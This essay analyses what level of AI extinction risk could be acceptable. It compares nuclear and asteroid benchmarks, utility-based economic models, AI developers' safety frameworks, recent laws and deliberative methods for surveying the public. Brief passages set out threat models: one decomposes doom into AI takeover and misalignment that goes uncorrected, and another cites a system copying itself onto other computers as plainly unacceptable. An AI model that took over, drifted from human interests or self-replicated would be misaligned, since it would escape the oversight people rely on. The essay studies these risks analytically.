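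Neither country's figures for individuals account for many people dying at once. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive added that an accident killing 50 or more people should have a chance of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the risks that society had tolerated around the refineries and gas terminals of Canvey Island, on the Thames. A regulator could not set a limit for human extinction this way, because no community has lived beside a comparable danger and had its complaints heard.

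### Which cancer risks US agencies regulated

Agencies don't always act on their official limits. In 1987 Curtis Travis and colleagues reviewed 132 US federal agency decisions about carcinogens and compared the estimated risk in each case with what the agency did.

The agencies regulated every chemical that gave individuals a lifetime cancer risk above about 4 in 1,000. With one exception, they did not regulate chemicals with a risk below 1 in a million. They tended to act at lower individual risks when a chemical could reach the whole population than when it affected only a small group.

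When a substance's risk was between 1 in a million and 4 in 1,000, a 4,000-fold range, agencies generally regulated it if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved, and otherwise did not.

These decisions were more orderly than most of the survey answers in earlier sections. Agencies working under different laws agreed on how to treat very large risks and very small ones, but they did not share an acceptable level of risk. Over most of the range of risk, they chose between options, as Fischhoff and Lichtenstein said people do, so the same risk could be acceptable in one factory and unacceptable in another where the remedy was cheaper.

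### From a meltdown to extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, used nuclear safety standards to estimate an acceptable risk of human extinction in an interview quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025). He argues that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

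Multiplying the limits by these factors gives the estimate of AI risk behind the conclusion:

1/100,000,000 × 100,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 in 1,000 a year.

Over a century, Russell's annual figure comes to about 9.5%. The same interview attributes estimates of 10% to Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% to Elon Musk and 25% to Amodei. Russell's figure roughly matches Pichai's if Pichai's covers the next hundred years.

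The argument depends heavily on the choice of meltdowns as the reference point. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, which reports on a talk in Munich, gives the accepted meltdown risk as 1 in a million a year, ten times the figure in the interview. Yet the limit for extinction is still 1 in 100 million, now with an asteroid as the comparison. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell's December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Musk and Sam Altman, in which he compared the risk with the background danger "from asteroids and so on" and again arrived at about 1 in 100 million a year.

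Several comparisons may give the same answer, or Russell may have had 1 in 100 million in mind as a suitably tiny number and used whichever comparison suited the audience.

Other reasonable starting points give different figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's working objective for serious damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser than Russell's figure for a meltdown. The historical rate is higher still, at about 1 in 4,000 a year. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed the cores of five reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide.

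Nuclear limits also normally apply to each reactor, while Russell's extinction limit presumably covers all the AI in the world. About 440 reactors are in operation, so if each had a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown per year, the chance of a meltdown somewhere would be about 1 in 23,000 per year.

Basing a limit for extinction on the limit for a nuclear meltdown requires another judgment, about how much stricter it should be. Russell makes it ten to a hundred times stricter. UN agencies estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, and extinction would kill about two million times as many. Scaling the limit in proportion to deaths would give 1 in 20 trillion a year.

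The asteroid comparison avoids that step because it starts with extinction, but "asteroids and so on" could mean either asteroids and comets or all natural risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million per century, or 1 in 100 million a year, which agrees with Russell's figure. Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, mostly because of supervolcanoes.

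| Starting point | Extinction limit per year |
|---|---|
| US objective for core damage, made 10 to 100 times stricter | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| All natural extinction risks, by Ord's estimate | 1 in a million |
| Asteroids and comets only, by Ord's estimate | 1 in 100 million |
| Meltdown at 1 in 10 million, made 10 to 100 times stricter (Russell) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
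| Meltdown at 1 in 10 million, scaled by number of deaths | 1 in 20 trillion |

Most of this leaves Russell's practical conclusion intact. Even the loosest limit in the table is a hundred times stricter than a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, so anyone who accepts that estimate of the danger, and agrees that safety standards from other industries should apply, must conclude that AI is far too dangerous. The size of the multiple is less reliable. In Koch's account, Russell said that we are off by a factor of 10 million, which is a hundred times the lower figure in the interview. The larger number comes from dividing some chief executives' estimate of 1 in 10 by 1 in 100 million, which compares a risk with no stated period to an annual limit.

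Russell has also proposed policies that do not depend on a particular number. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told US senators that developers should have to prove to regulators that their systems are safe before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He called "safe" too ill-defined to serve as a requirement, and recommended first ruling out obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself onto other computers. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

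In the testimony, however, Russell presented 1 in 100 million as roughly what "the human race would accept as reasonable". Existing surveys don't support this claim about people's tolerances. Only half of the respondents in SARA 2025 refused to accept a 1% risk in return for large benefits, which is as much risk as Russell's limit would allow over a million years.

### How much risk a richer future could justify

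Russell's comparisons leave out what people would gain from AI. Economists start with the gain. They give each year of life a *utility*, a number for how good it is, and count being dead as zero. Let *u*₀ be the utility of a year without advanced AI and *u*₁ the utility of a year with it. If developing AI carries a one-off extinction risk *d*, a person should accept when

(1 − *d*)*u*₁ ≥ *u*₀, which is the same as *d* ≤ 1 − *u*₀/*u*₁.

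To get a number, economists need to know how much a year of life is worth and how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. For someone with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, a standard formula is

*u*(*c*) = 6 + (*c*^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ).

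The *curvature* γ measures how fast additional consumption loses value. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of *c*, so each doubling of consumption adds the same utility. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before.

Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer. With logarithmic utility, *u*₁ is 6 + ln 10 ≈ 8.3, so the limit is 1 − 6/8.3 ≈ 28%. With a curvature of 2, *u*₁ is 6.9 and the limit falls to 13%.

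| Curvature | Utility when ten times richer | Highest acceptable extinction risk | The same, with unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 8.30 | 28% | Approaches 100% |
| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

The last column shows why economists argue about the curvature of utility. Under logarithmic utility, enough wealth can compensate for almost any risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, utility cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would not justify a risk above one in seven.

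The economist Charles Jones used this approach in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In Jones's simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction for as long as people use it, and society has to decide when to stop. Under logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + 0.1*T* times annual consumption after *T* years of growth. Society should stop when the gain from one more year equals the expected loss:

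0.10 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1*T*), so *T* = 40.

By then people would be about 55 times richer, and the total chance of extinction would have been about one in three. If the curvature is 2 and the facts about AI are unchanged, the best time to stop in the same calculation is after about four and a half years, with a total risk of around 4%.

Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives. Extra money loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life is the same kind of good as the years they stand to lose. Take the 20 additional years in the Australian survey, and a person who expects to live for another 40. With a curvature of 2 and a tenfold rise in consumption, the limit goes from 13% to

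1 − (40 × 6)/(60 × 6.9) ≈ 42%.

### Why a second model is more cautious

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk. If nobody can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer to go without transformative AI (AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans). They say that only unbounded utility, such as logarithmic utility, can overturn this result.

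They try curvatures of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, and prefer values above 1 because most estimates of individuals' attitudes to risk fall there. They say Jones treats AI as a single gamble, whereas they also allow for danger that arrives late, either from systems that serve human interests at first and later drift away from them, or from growth whose side effects gradually become lethal.

They also set utility to zero at the minimum consumption that keeps people alive, whereas Jones ties it to the value of a year of life. With a curvature of 2, their utility function is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of that minimum. In the one-off formula above, this gives a ceiling on acceptable risk of 1/*C*, however rich AI might make people. A society living at 10 times subsistence should accept at most a 10% risk, and one at 50 times subsistence at most 2%. The table's ceiling of one in seven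 corresponds to 7 times subsistence. Economists who set subsistence at different levels will therefore accept different risks of extinction, even if they agree on everything else.

Growiec and Prettner also show why a probability of doom is a poor summary of a gamble. They divide it into the chances that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), takes over (*p*₂), is misaligned from the start (*p*₃), or fails to correct its goals later (*p*₄):

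*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If each probability is 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%, and the chance of explosive growth under a benevolent AI is only about 6%. In another illustration, AI certainly arrives and has an 80% chance of taking over, but the last two probabilities are 10% each. The chance of doom is then 15%, and the chance of the good outcome is 65%. A person could sensibly refuse the first gamble and accept the second, but a single limit on the chance of extinction would barely distinguish them.

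### The alternative matters here too

The simple formula compares AI now with no advanced AI ever. A more realistic alternative might be to wait ten years until researchers have made the technology safe. With a curvature of 2, someone who will live for another 40 years can either have 40 years at a utility of 6.9, with some risk, or 10 years at 6 followed by 30 at 6.9. The limit becomes

1 − (10 × 6 + 30 × 6.9)/(40 × 6.9) ≈ 3.3%.

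If the same calculation covers everyone who lives over the next thousand years, the delay loses ten years out of a thousand, and the limit falls from the original 13% to about 0.13%, even though curvature and the value of a life-year stay the same.

The value of a life-year is itself uncertain. Estimates come partly from surveys and partly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, and earlier sections described how such figures depend on the reference point. Asking prices are typically about seven times paying prices. If a year of life is worth 42 times annual consumption instead of 6, a difference of the same size, the risk limit for a tenfold rise in consumption falls from 13% to about 2%.

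Curvature has a similar weakness. Economists estimate it from how people save, work and gamble with money, and the formula assumes that the same number describes their attitude to human extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory" and urge caution. They add that people may accept more risk of their own death than of human extinction, because their children can live on after them but not after an extinction.

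Even so, the formula is easier to examine than a survey answer, because a critic can see which assumption produces the 13%, change it and recalculate. A respondent who says "one percent" may be unable to explain how they arrived at that figure.

Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year adds up to about 1 in a million over a century, and the economists' limits of 8% to 28% are roughly 80,000 to 280,000 times higher. The difference comes from the methods' starting points, not from questionnaire wording. Russell began with the risks people tolerate from power stations and asteroids, while the economists began with what people would give up to be rich. Choosing a starting point means deciding which features of the decision matter, and expertise in computer science or economics does not settle that.

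### What AI developers have written down

Companies that build frontier AI have made a related choice by leaving out the probability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. None of the twelve met the criterion of expressing risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

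Some AI developers' frameworks specify how severe the harms they address must be. xAI's refers to more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or terrorist cyberattacks. OpenAI's counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, including economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term, and sets no acceptance criteria for AI that pursues goals of its own.

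Defining how severe a harm must be does not specify what probability of that harm is acceptable. Two companies could both promise to prevent the deaths of thousands of people, yet one could stop at a 0.01% chance of those deaths while the other continued at 10%. Outsiders would struggle to show that either had broken its promise.

OpenAI and Anthropic also allow themselves to judge their safeguards against what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy as saying that if another developer released dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, the additional risk from Anthropic "would be small", and it might lower its own requirements. The rival's model then becomes the reference point. If the world already faces a 2% risk, a company that adds 0.1 percentage points can call its contribution small. If ten companies do this, the total risk rises to 3% without any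 of them exceeding a limit.

Developers have a reasonable excuse for not stating probabilities, since nobody knows how to measure the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. They can at least test whether it helps a novice make a pathogen. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are enough. They also argue that a written figure would let outsiders notice if the company later relaxed it.

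AI companies' behaviour does not reveal what level of risk their leaders consider acceptable. Fortune (2026) reports Russell's view that each chief executive of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its leader. If so, a company might continue even if its chief executive considers the risk intolerable.

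### What the law requires, and whom the companies asked

Recent laws rely on these frameworks but do not set the probability that the frameworks leave out. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. A company that commits to a precise limit can be fined for exceeding it, so the law may encourage companies to keep their limits vague.

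The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which asks them to define their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable and to explain how they will apply them. The criteria can be based on a model's capabilities, so a signatory does not have to state a probability. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Judges often decide what is unreasonable, but usually after an accident and by comparison with what other careful people do.

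Each of the three texts therefore either quantifies the harm but describes its likelihood in words, or leaves the criteria to the company. This could be deliberate, because a legislature that wrote "one in a million" into law would have to defend it against people who wanted one in a thousand or one in a billion. It would also need a method for checking compliance, and none exists.

AI companies set their own risk tolerances, but Stelling and colleagues found that none of the companies they reviewed had documented a process for doing so. They also checked for signs that the companies had sought outside guidance or public input, and nearly all scored zero. Google DeepMind received 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums, neither of which involves the public. The review covered only written commitments, so a company could have consulted people without recording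 it in its framework.

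## Trials of deliberation and structured questioning

If an AI company or a government asked the public how much risk is acceptable, it could explain the risk with pictures, help people work through the trade-offs one at a time, or bring them together for a day to debate it. People who construct their preferences while answering might form more stable ones with this kind of help than they would when answering a one-line survey question.

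A stable answer should stay about the same when the interviewer rewords the question, when a different group of similar people goes through the procedure, and when the same people answer again weeks later. Researchers have tried several procedures, but each trial tested only some of these conditions.

### Breaking the question into parts

In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) argued that ordinary contingent valuation surveys fail largely because they make unrealistic mental demands on people. A respondent has to think of everything that matters about a forest or a river, weigh it all and turn the result into dollars, usually within a few minutes. They proposed borrowing from multiattribute utility theory, in which people judge each feature of an option separately and the analyst combines the judgments.

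The same approach could produce an acceptable level of AI risk without anyone having to name one. Suppose an AI project would give people ten more years of healthy life and double their incomes, but might cause a catastrophe. The interviewer asks a respondent to compare three changes: cutting the risk from 1% to zero, gaining the ten years, and doubling everyone's income. The respondent gives 100 points to the most valuable change, which is cutting the risk, then 60 to the extra years and 20 to the income. If each part of the risk matters equally, the answers imply a tolerance of

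(60 + 20)/100 × 1% = 0.8%.

The interviewer can show the respondent this figure and ask whether it seems right. If it does not, they can go back and find out which judgment the respondent wants to change.

This method can expose scope insensitivity but does not prevent it. If the first change is made ten times as large, a cut from 10% to zero, the two benefits should get only 6 and 2 points. A respondent who still gives them 60 and 20 has an implied tolerance of 8%, and the interviewer can point out the conflict.

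*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a test of a similar procedure with two managers of oyster habitats. The procedure was meant to reduce the prominence effect, the extra weight that people give the most important feature when they choose, and the managers' final weights seemed free of it. This tests whether preferences stay stable when they are asked about in different ways, but two people are too few to show that the procedure generally works.

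### A building code

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compared measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the researcher helps to build values instead of digging up existing ones. They proposed a "building code" of guidelines to reduce faults in this process.

Earlier experiments and surveys suggest what such a code would have to cover for AI risk:

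| Fault | How it could affect an answer about AI | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Taking too narrow a view | The respondent compares the project only with life as it is today | Describe the realistic alternatives, such as a delay or a rival's project |
| Mixing beliefs with values | The respondent refuses because they doubt the promised benefits | Ask separately what they think will happen |
| Avoiding the trade-off | The respondent always picks the lower risk | Ask what they would give up to get it |
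| Ignoring quantities | The respondent reacts to 1% and 0.1% in the same way | Show the whole range and ask about several levels of risk |
| Sticking to the first number | The respondent's limit stays close to the first risk mentioned | Vary the first number and let people revise their answers at the end |

Payne and colleagues added that the right code depends on the study's purpose. A pollster who wants to predict a referendum on AI should question people under the conditions in which they will vote, including the slogans and misunderstandings. A government designing a policy should give people the best possible conditions for working out what they want. The second kind of study may predict the referendum badly without being flawed.

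### Ladders and dots

Pictures are one of the simplest ways to help people take quantities into account. Hammitt and Graham had tried verbal comparisons, telling some respondents that an annual risk of 20 in 100,000 was like 105 minutes in a year, but the amounts these respondents offered to pay were no more sensitive to the size of a risk reduction than other respondents' offers. Part of the problem was that some people misunderstood the numbers, since 32% of respondents in one of their surveys did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000.

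*Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) tested three visual aids. A preliminary version of the study, in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), describes the set-up and gives results from 1,104 telephone interviews.

Americans considered buying a side-impact airbag that would lower their annual risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. The interviewers told some people that their present risk was 2 in 10,000 and others that it was 2.5 in 10,000. The second group would get twice the reduction, so they should have offered to pay almost twice as much.

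Before the interview, most participants received a visual aid by post. Some got a sheet with 25,000 dots. Others got a "risk ladder" that marked familiar dangers, such as dying in a fire or being struck by lightning. The ladder had either a linear scale or a logarithmic one, on which equal steps multiply the risk by equal amounts, so that very small risks are as easy to tell apart as large ones. A fourth group got no aid. The researchers' preliminary equations imply these typical payments:

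| Visual aid | For the smaller reduction | For the larger reduction | Ratio (about 2 in theory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 dots | $159 | $306 | 1.92 |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| None | $233 | $256 | 1.10 |

In the study's final analysis, people given any of the three aids offered to pay detectably more for the larger reduction, while people without an aid did not. Only the dots and the logarithmic ladder gave results consistent with payments in proportion to the reduction. This is weak evidence of proportionality, because in the preliminary data the true ratio for the dots could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.9. Even the difference between the dots and no aid falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

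The table also shows that, for the smaller risk reduction, people shown the linear ladder would pay $279 and those shown the dots only $159, a difference hard to attribute to chance. These amounts imply values of about $5.6 million and $3.2 million for preventing a death. A good picture can make people's answers better reflect the size of the risk, but the choice of picture still affects how much they offer.

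The experiment tested whether answers varied appropriately with the amount of risk. It included no rewording of the question and no repeat interviews. The dots would also be hard to use for the smallest risks people discuss in connection with AI, since showing a chance of 1 in 30 million would take 1,200 sheets.

### Ranking risks in groups

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more ambitious procedure, which takes most of a day. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) observed in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that public agencies had often asked people to rank risks, but had described the risks inconsistently and had not checked whether another group would rank them the same way.

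In one method for ranking risks, participants read a summary sheet about each hazard and rank the hazards by concern. They also say how much they care about particular features, such as the average number of deaths a year or the most deaths in a single event, and the researchers calculate a second ranking from these answers. Each participant considers why the two rankings differ. The group then discusses the hazards and agrees on a ranking, after which each participant privately makes a final ranking, which may differ from the group's.

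Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested deliberation with 218 risk managers, who ranked the dangers facing pupils at a fictitious middle school. The managers' direct rankings agreed reasonably well with rankings calculated from the features they cared about, a comparison that tests procedure invariance. Managers also came to agree more with one another, and the average correlation between two managers' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

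Agreement could rise because people learned about the hazards or because they gave in to the group. Managers' final rankings followed the group's ranking about twice as closely as they followed the managers' own first rankings, so the discussion clearly mattered, but this result alone doesn't rule out either explanation.

A later trial, held in 2012, had 26 members of the public in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica spend five to six hours ranking ten threats to the United States. Three separate groups produced similar rankings overall, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.88. All three put pandemic influenza first or second and cyberattacks ninth or tenth. But they disagreed about a terrorist nuclear explosion, which has never occurred. One group ranked it first, one ranked it third and one sixth.

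People in these groups disagreed about how likely a nuclear terrorist attack was. Some pointed out that no terrorist had ever set off a nuclear weapon, while others argued that weapons always spread eventually. They could not settle this from the summary sheets, because the experts' estimates had a wider range for nuclear terrorism than for any other hazard. The probability of an AI catastrophe is also hard to settle, and a group that argues about it may never discuss what probability would be acceptable.

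Hurricane Sandy struck the east coast between the first and second workshops. The researchers found no significant change in how people ranked hurricanes. That is mildly encouraging, but with groups of eight or nine people, they could have detected only a very large effect.

The method also seems to work across cultures. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports a trial in China in which the direct and calculated rankings were again consistent and agreement rose during the exercise. Cultural differences did not substantially affect how well the method worked.

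But deliberation may not explain all of this stability. In *Risk Prioritization in the Food Domain Using Deliberative and Survey Methods*, Siegrist, Hübner and Hartmann (2018) had people rank 28 hazards from food and everyday items before and after a group discussion. The two rankings were very similar, and so was that of another group of laypeople who ranked the hazards without information or discussion. People may already have had firm views on food. If so, a short questionnaire could have produced much the same ranking as several hours of deliberation.

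More information also did not make laypeople rank hazards as experts did. The two groups in Siegrist and colleagues' study differed significantly on 18 of the 28 hazards. Whether people judge hazards separately or together can matter more than how much they read about them. In a survey of 2,065 people about 12 environmental risks, respondents disagreed with an earlier expert assessment when they judged each risk alone, but when they compared all 12, their ranking was close to the experts'.

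A more basic limitation of rankings is that they do not show how much greater one risk is than another, as analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security noted when it considered the Carnegie Mellon method for its own planning. Setting an acceptable-risk level requires that information. People can agree that nuclear terrorism is worse than an oil spill without agreeing on a tolerable chance of either, much as Ariely's students could rank products but not price them.

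### Hearing the other wording

In 2004, the political scientist James Druckman gave different groups opposite wordings of the same facts, which none of these ranking trials did. He used the disease problem and several others like it. Participants who read only one wording and answered alone showed the usual framing effects. Others also read the opposite wording before answering, or first discussed the problem in a small group.

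Framing effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people had read both wordings or talked to someone who had read the other one. Discussion helped less reliably when everyone in the group had read the same wording. People who have all read "400 people will die" can talk at length without anyone mentioning that 200 will live.

This is the most direct evidence that debate can protect people from framing. However, some of the improvement is almost automatic, because once both groups have seen both wordings, they have the same information and differ only in what they saw first. Even when the groups agree, their answer may not be neutral, since death rates seemed to dominate when people in the medical studies saw both wordings.

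For AI risk, the result suggests that who is in a discussion group matters more than how long they talk. If an organiser gives everyone the same briefing on "a 1% chance of catastrophe", an afternoon of conversation probably won't remove the influence of that phrase.

### Deliberation about AI tools

In 2025, the British innovation charity Nesta ran 36 deliberative workshops with 281 members of the public to find out whether they considered the risks of two public-sector AI tools acceptable. Nesta reports that the tools' developers accepted all of the participants' recommendations.

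Consult is a tool that sorts replies to government consultations into themes. According to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), 144 people broadly reflective of the UK public discussed it in 18 small groups. They heard how it worked, what its benefits and risks were, and what its developers were doing about the risks. By the end, 45% thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 29% thought the opposite.

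Participants were much less worried about Consult than about AI tools in general, for which more than half were "very concerned" about every risk on the list. The organisers asked about Consult later, so some of the difference may come from what participants had learned in the meantime. But it also fits the view that people accept options rather than levels of risk, since participants could see what Consult was for and that officials would check its work.

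The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% during the process, a change of about 16 people. Nesta treats this as a benefit of taking part. The rise doesn't show whether participants' views were stable, because they had learned something before answering again. To find out whether the new answers were steadier than the old ones, the organisers would have needed to brief some groups differently or ask everyone again a month later.

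The participants never had to say how likely a harm could be before it became unacceptable. They complained that the organisers had not quantified the risks well, and more than three-quarters remained concerned that someone could manipulate the model. A tool for sorting consultation replies is also a relatively low-stakes example. If it fails, an official may misread public opinion, and the government can stop using it.

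### Who chooses the briefing?

These procedures give organisers a lot of influence. Organisers decided that Corso's participants would see dots or a ladder, that each sheet on a threat to the United States would list 17 features, and that Nesta's participants would hear about the safeguards from the people who had built the tool. A critic can object that deliberation replaces a one-sentence frame with a day-long one that is harder to inspect. The airbag results support this objection, since the amount Corso's participants would pay depended on which picture they saw.

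The Carnegie Mellon researchers planned to test the briefing itself. *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck, 2000), a progress report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a plan to compare four ways of informing people. One group would read short verbal descriptions, a second would see tables of numbers for hazards called only "Risk A" or "Risk B", a third would get both, and a fourth would get the full summary sheets. The anonymous tables are a useful check because they show how people rank a hazard without being frightened by its name.

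The team also put its materials online. It argued that decision makers need both a final ranking and a "thick description" of where people agreed, where they disagreed and which risks were likely to cause trouble.

This is a good reply, but it requires many participants. If Nesta had divided its 144 participants among four briefings, each would have had 36 people. A difference between two briefings would need to reach about 23 percentage points before the organisers could rule out chance. The threshold would be even higher because people who talk to one another don't give independent answers. The usual wording of the disease problem produces a gap of about 23 points. Most deliberations are therefore too small to detect the effect they should be checking for.

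Researchers cannot test every variation in materials or procedure. They can test two sets of comparison risks or two orders of speakers, but a critic can always propose a third. Publishing the materials at least lets the critic run that test.

### A specimen procedure

An organisation that wanted a public limit on AI risk could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Describe one choice.** Companies can release a powerful AI system now or wait ten years while researchers make it safer. The briefing states the benefits of each option, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and explains what rival developers would probably do.
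2. **Ask about beliefs first.** Participants say how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they expect the benefits to arrive. They then answer the remaining questions as if the briefing were correct.
3. **Explain the scale.** Everyone gets a logarithmic ladder that marks many familiar risks, including both driving and flying.
4. **Ask for decisions in four versions.** Participants say whether they would accept the release at a series of different risks. Half see percentages and half see "1 in *X*". Within each half, some start at 10% and work down, and the others start at 1 in a million and work up.
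5. **Mix the groups.** Each group of eight has two people from every version. They hear a case for release and a case for waiting, compare their answers and discuss why they differ.
6. **Ask again in private.** Participants answer once more after the discussion. A month later they answer again at home, in the opposite format and from the opposite starting point.
7. **Publish everything.** This includes the briefing, the speakers' scripts and the results for each version and each group.

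The stability check compares participants' last two answers. If forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, for example, the organisers count how many participants refuse that risk both times, how many accept it both times and how many switch.

| Invented result | Refuse both times | Accept both times | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Second survey | 42% | 28% | 30% |

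In the first survey, a majority refuses the risk however the switchers answer. In the second, the switchers decide the outcome, so an organiser could obtain either majority by choosing when and how to ask. The organisers should also check that the result does not depend on a few groups in which one person persuaded everyone else.

With 400 people in each version, the organisers could detect a gap of about 7 points between two versions in the answers people give before the discussion. This would require 1,600 participants in 200 groups. At $100 per person, the rate paid at the 2012 workshops, the fees would total $160,000.

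If the majority at a 2% risk depends on people who change their answers, the organisers can still look at other levels of risk. For example, 80% of people might refuse a 10% risk every time, and 70% might accept a risk of 1 in a million every time. The organisers could then report both figures and say that the public has no settled answer in between.

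## Arguments over whether unstable answers can carry authority

When the public's answers are stable only for very high and very low risks, a supporter of the authority claim can still point to those answers. A critic could say that answers that change so easily never deserved authority, and that the government should ask experts instead. Political scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists have had versions of this dispute for decades, mostly about policies unrelated to AI.

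### Attitudes without preferences

The political scientist Larry Bartels thinks that on many issues the public has no preference for a government to obey. In *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (2003), he argues that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". They react favourably or unfavourably to particular descriptions of things. These reactions are neither meaningless nor irrational, but they don't add up to the complete and consistent ranking of policies that many theories of democracy assume.

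In American surveys from 1984 to 1986, 20–25% of people said the country spent too little on "welfare", but 63–65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". In 1950, pollsters asked half of a national sample whether the United States should let Communist reporters work there, and 36% said yes. They asked the other half the same question after first asking whether a Communist country should let in American reporters, and 73% said yes to the Communist reporters.

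The 73% looks like the better guide to opinion on reporters, because the extra question reminded people of fairness, which many of them considered relevant. But other considerations, such as spying, are also relevant, and no questionnaire can mention them all. The welfare example is even harder, because neither wording adds a reason that the other leaves out. Bartels knows of no sensible way to decide which result shows what the public really thinks.

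Wording can also affect real votes. In 1997 the city council of Houston, Texas, rewrote a referendum question. The original would have asked voters whether to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment", and polls suggested they would say yes. The council instead asked whether to ban affirmative action in city contracts and hiring, and voters said no by 55% to 45%. Both wordings had the same legal effect. A referendum on AI could similarly ask about "a 1% risk of human extinction" or "research that is 99% certain to be safe".

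Bartels also doubts that a few days of organised deliberation, which he calls "democracy camp", would help people reconcile their attitudes to "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Druckman's experiments give some reason for more optimism, since hearing the opposite wording often removed the framing effect. But they don't show which wording people should hear first, or what else the organisers should tell them.

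Some of Bartels's own evidence suggests a different reply, that unstable answers can still settle some questions. In three experiments in the 1970s, 44–48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. Neither wording produced a majority for stopping the speech, so a government could know that a ban lacked majority support, but not exactly how many people favoured it.

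### Mistakes or values

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to public opinion on risk for a different reason, that much of it is mistaken. In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein argues that people are sometimes afraid when there is no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks because of *bounded rationality*, the limits on their time, knowledge and ability to reason. *Laws of Fear* (2005) proposed giving more power to expert agencies that politicians cannot easily influence. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), a research group that includes some of Sunstein's critics, the reasoning behind this proposal is that the public relies too much on quick, intuitive judgment, while agency staff can work through a problem slowly and deliberately.

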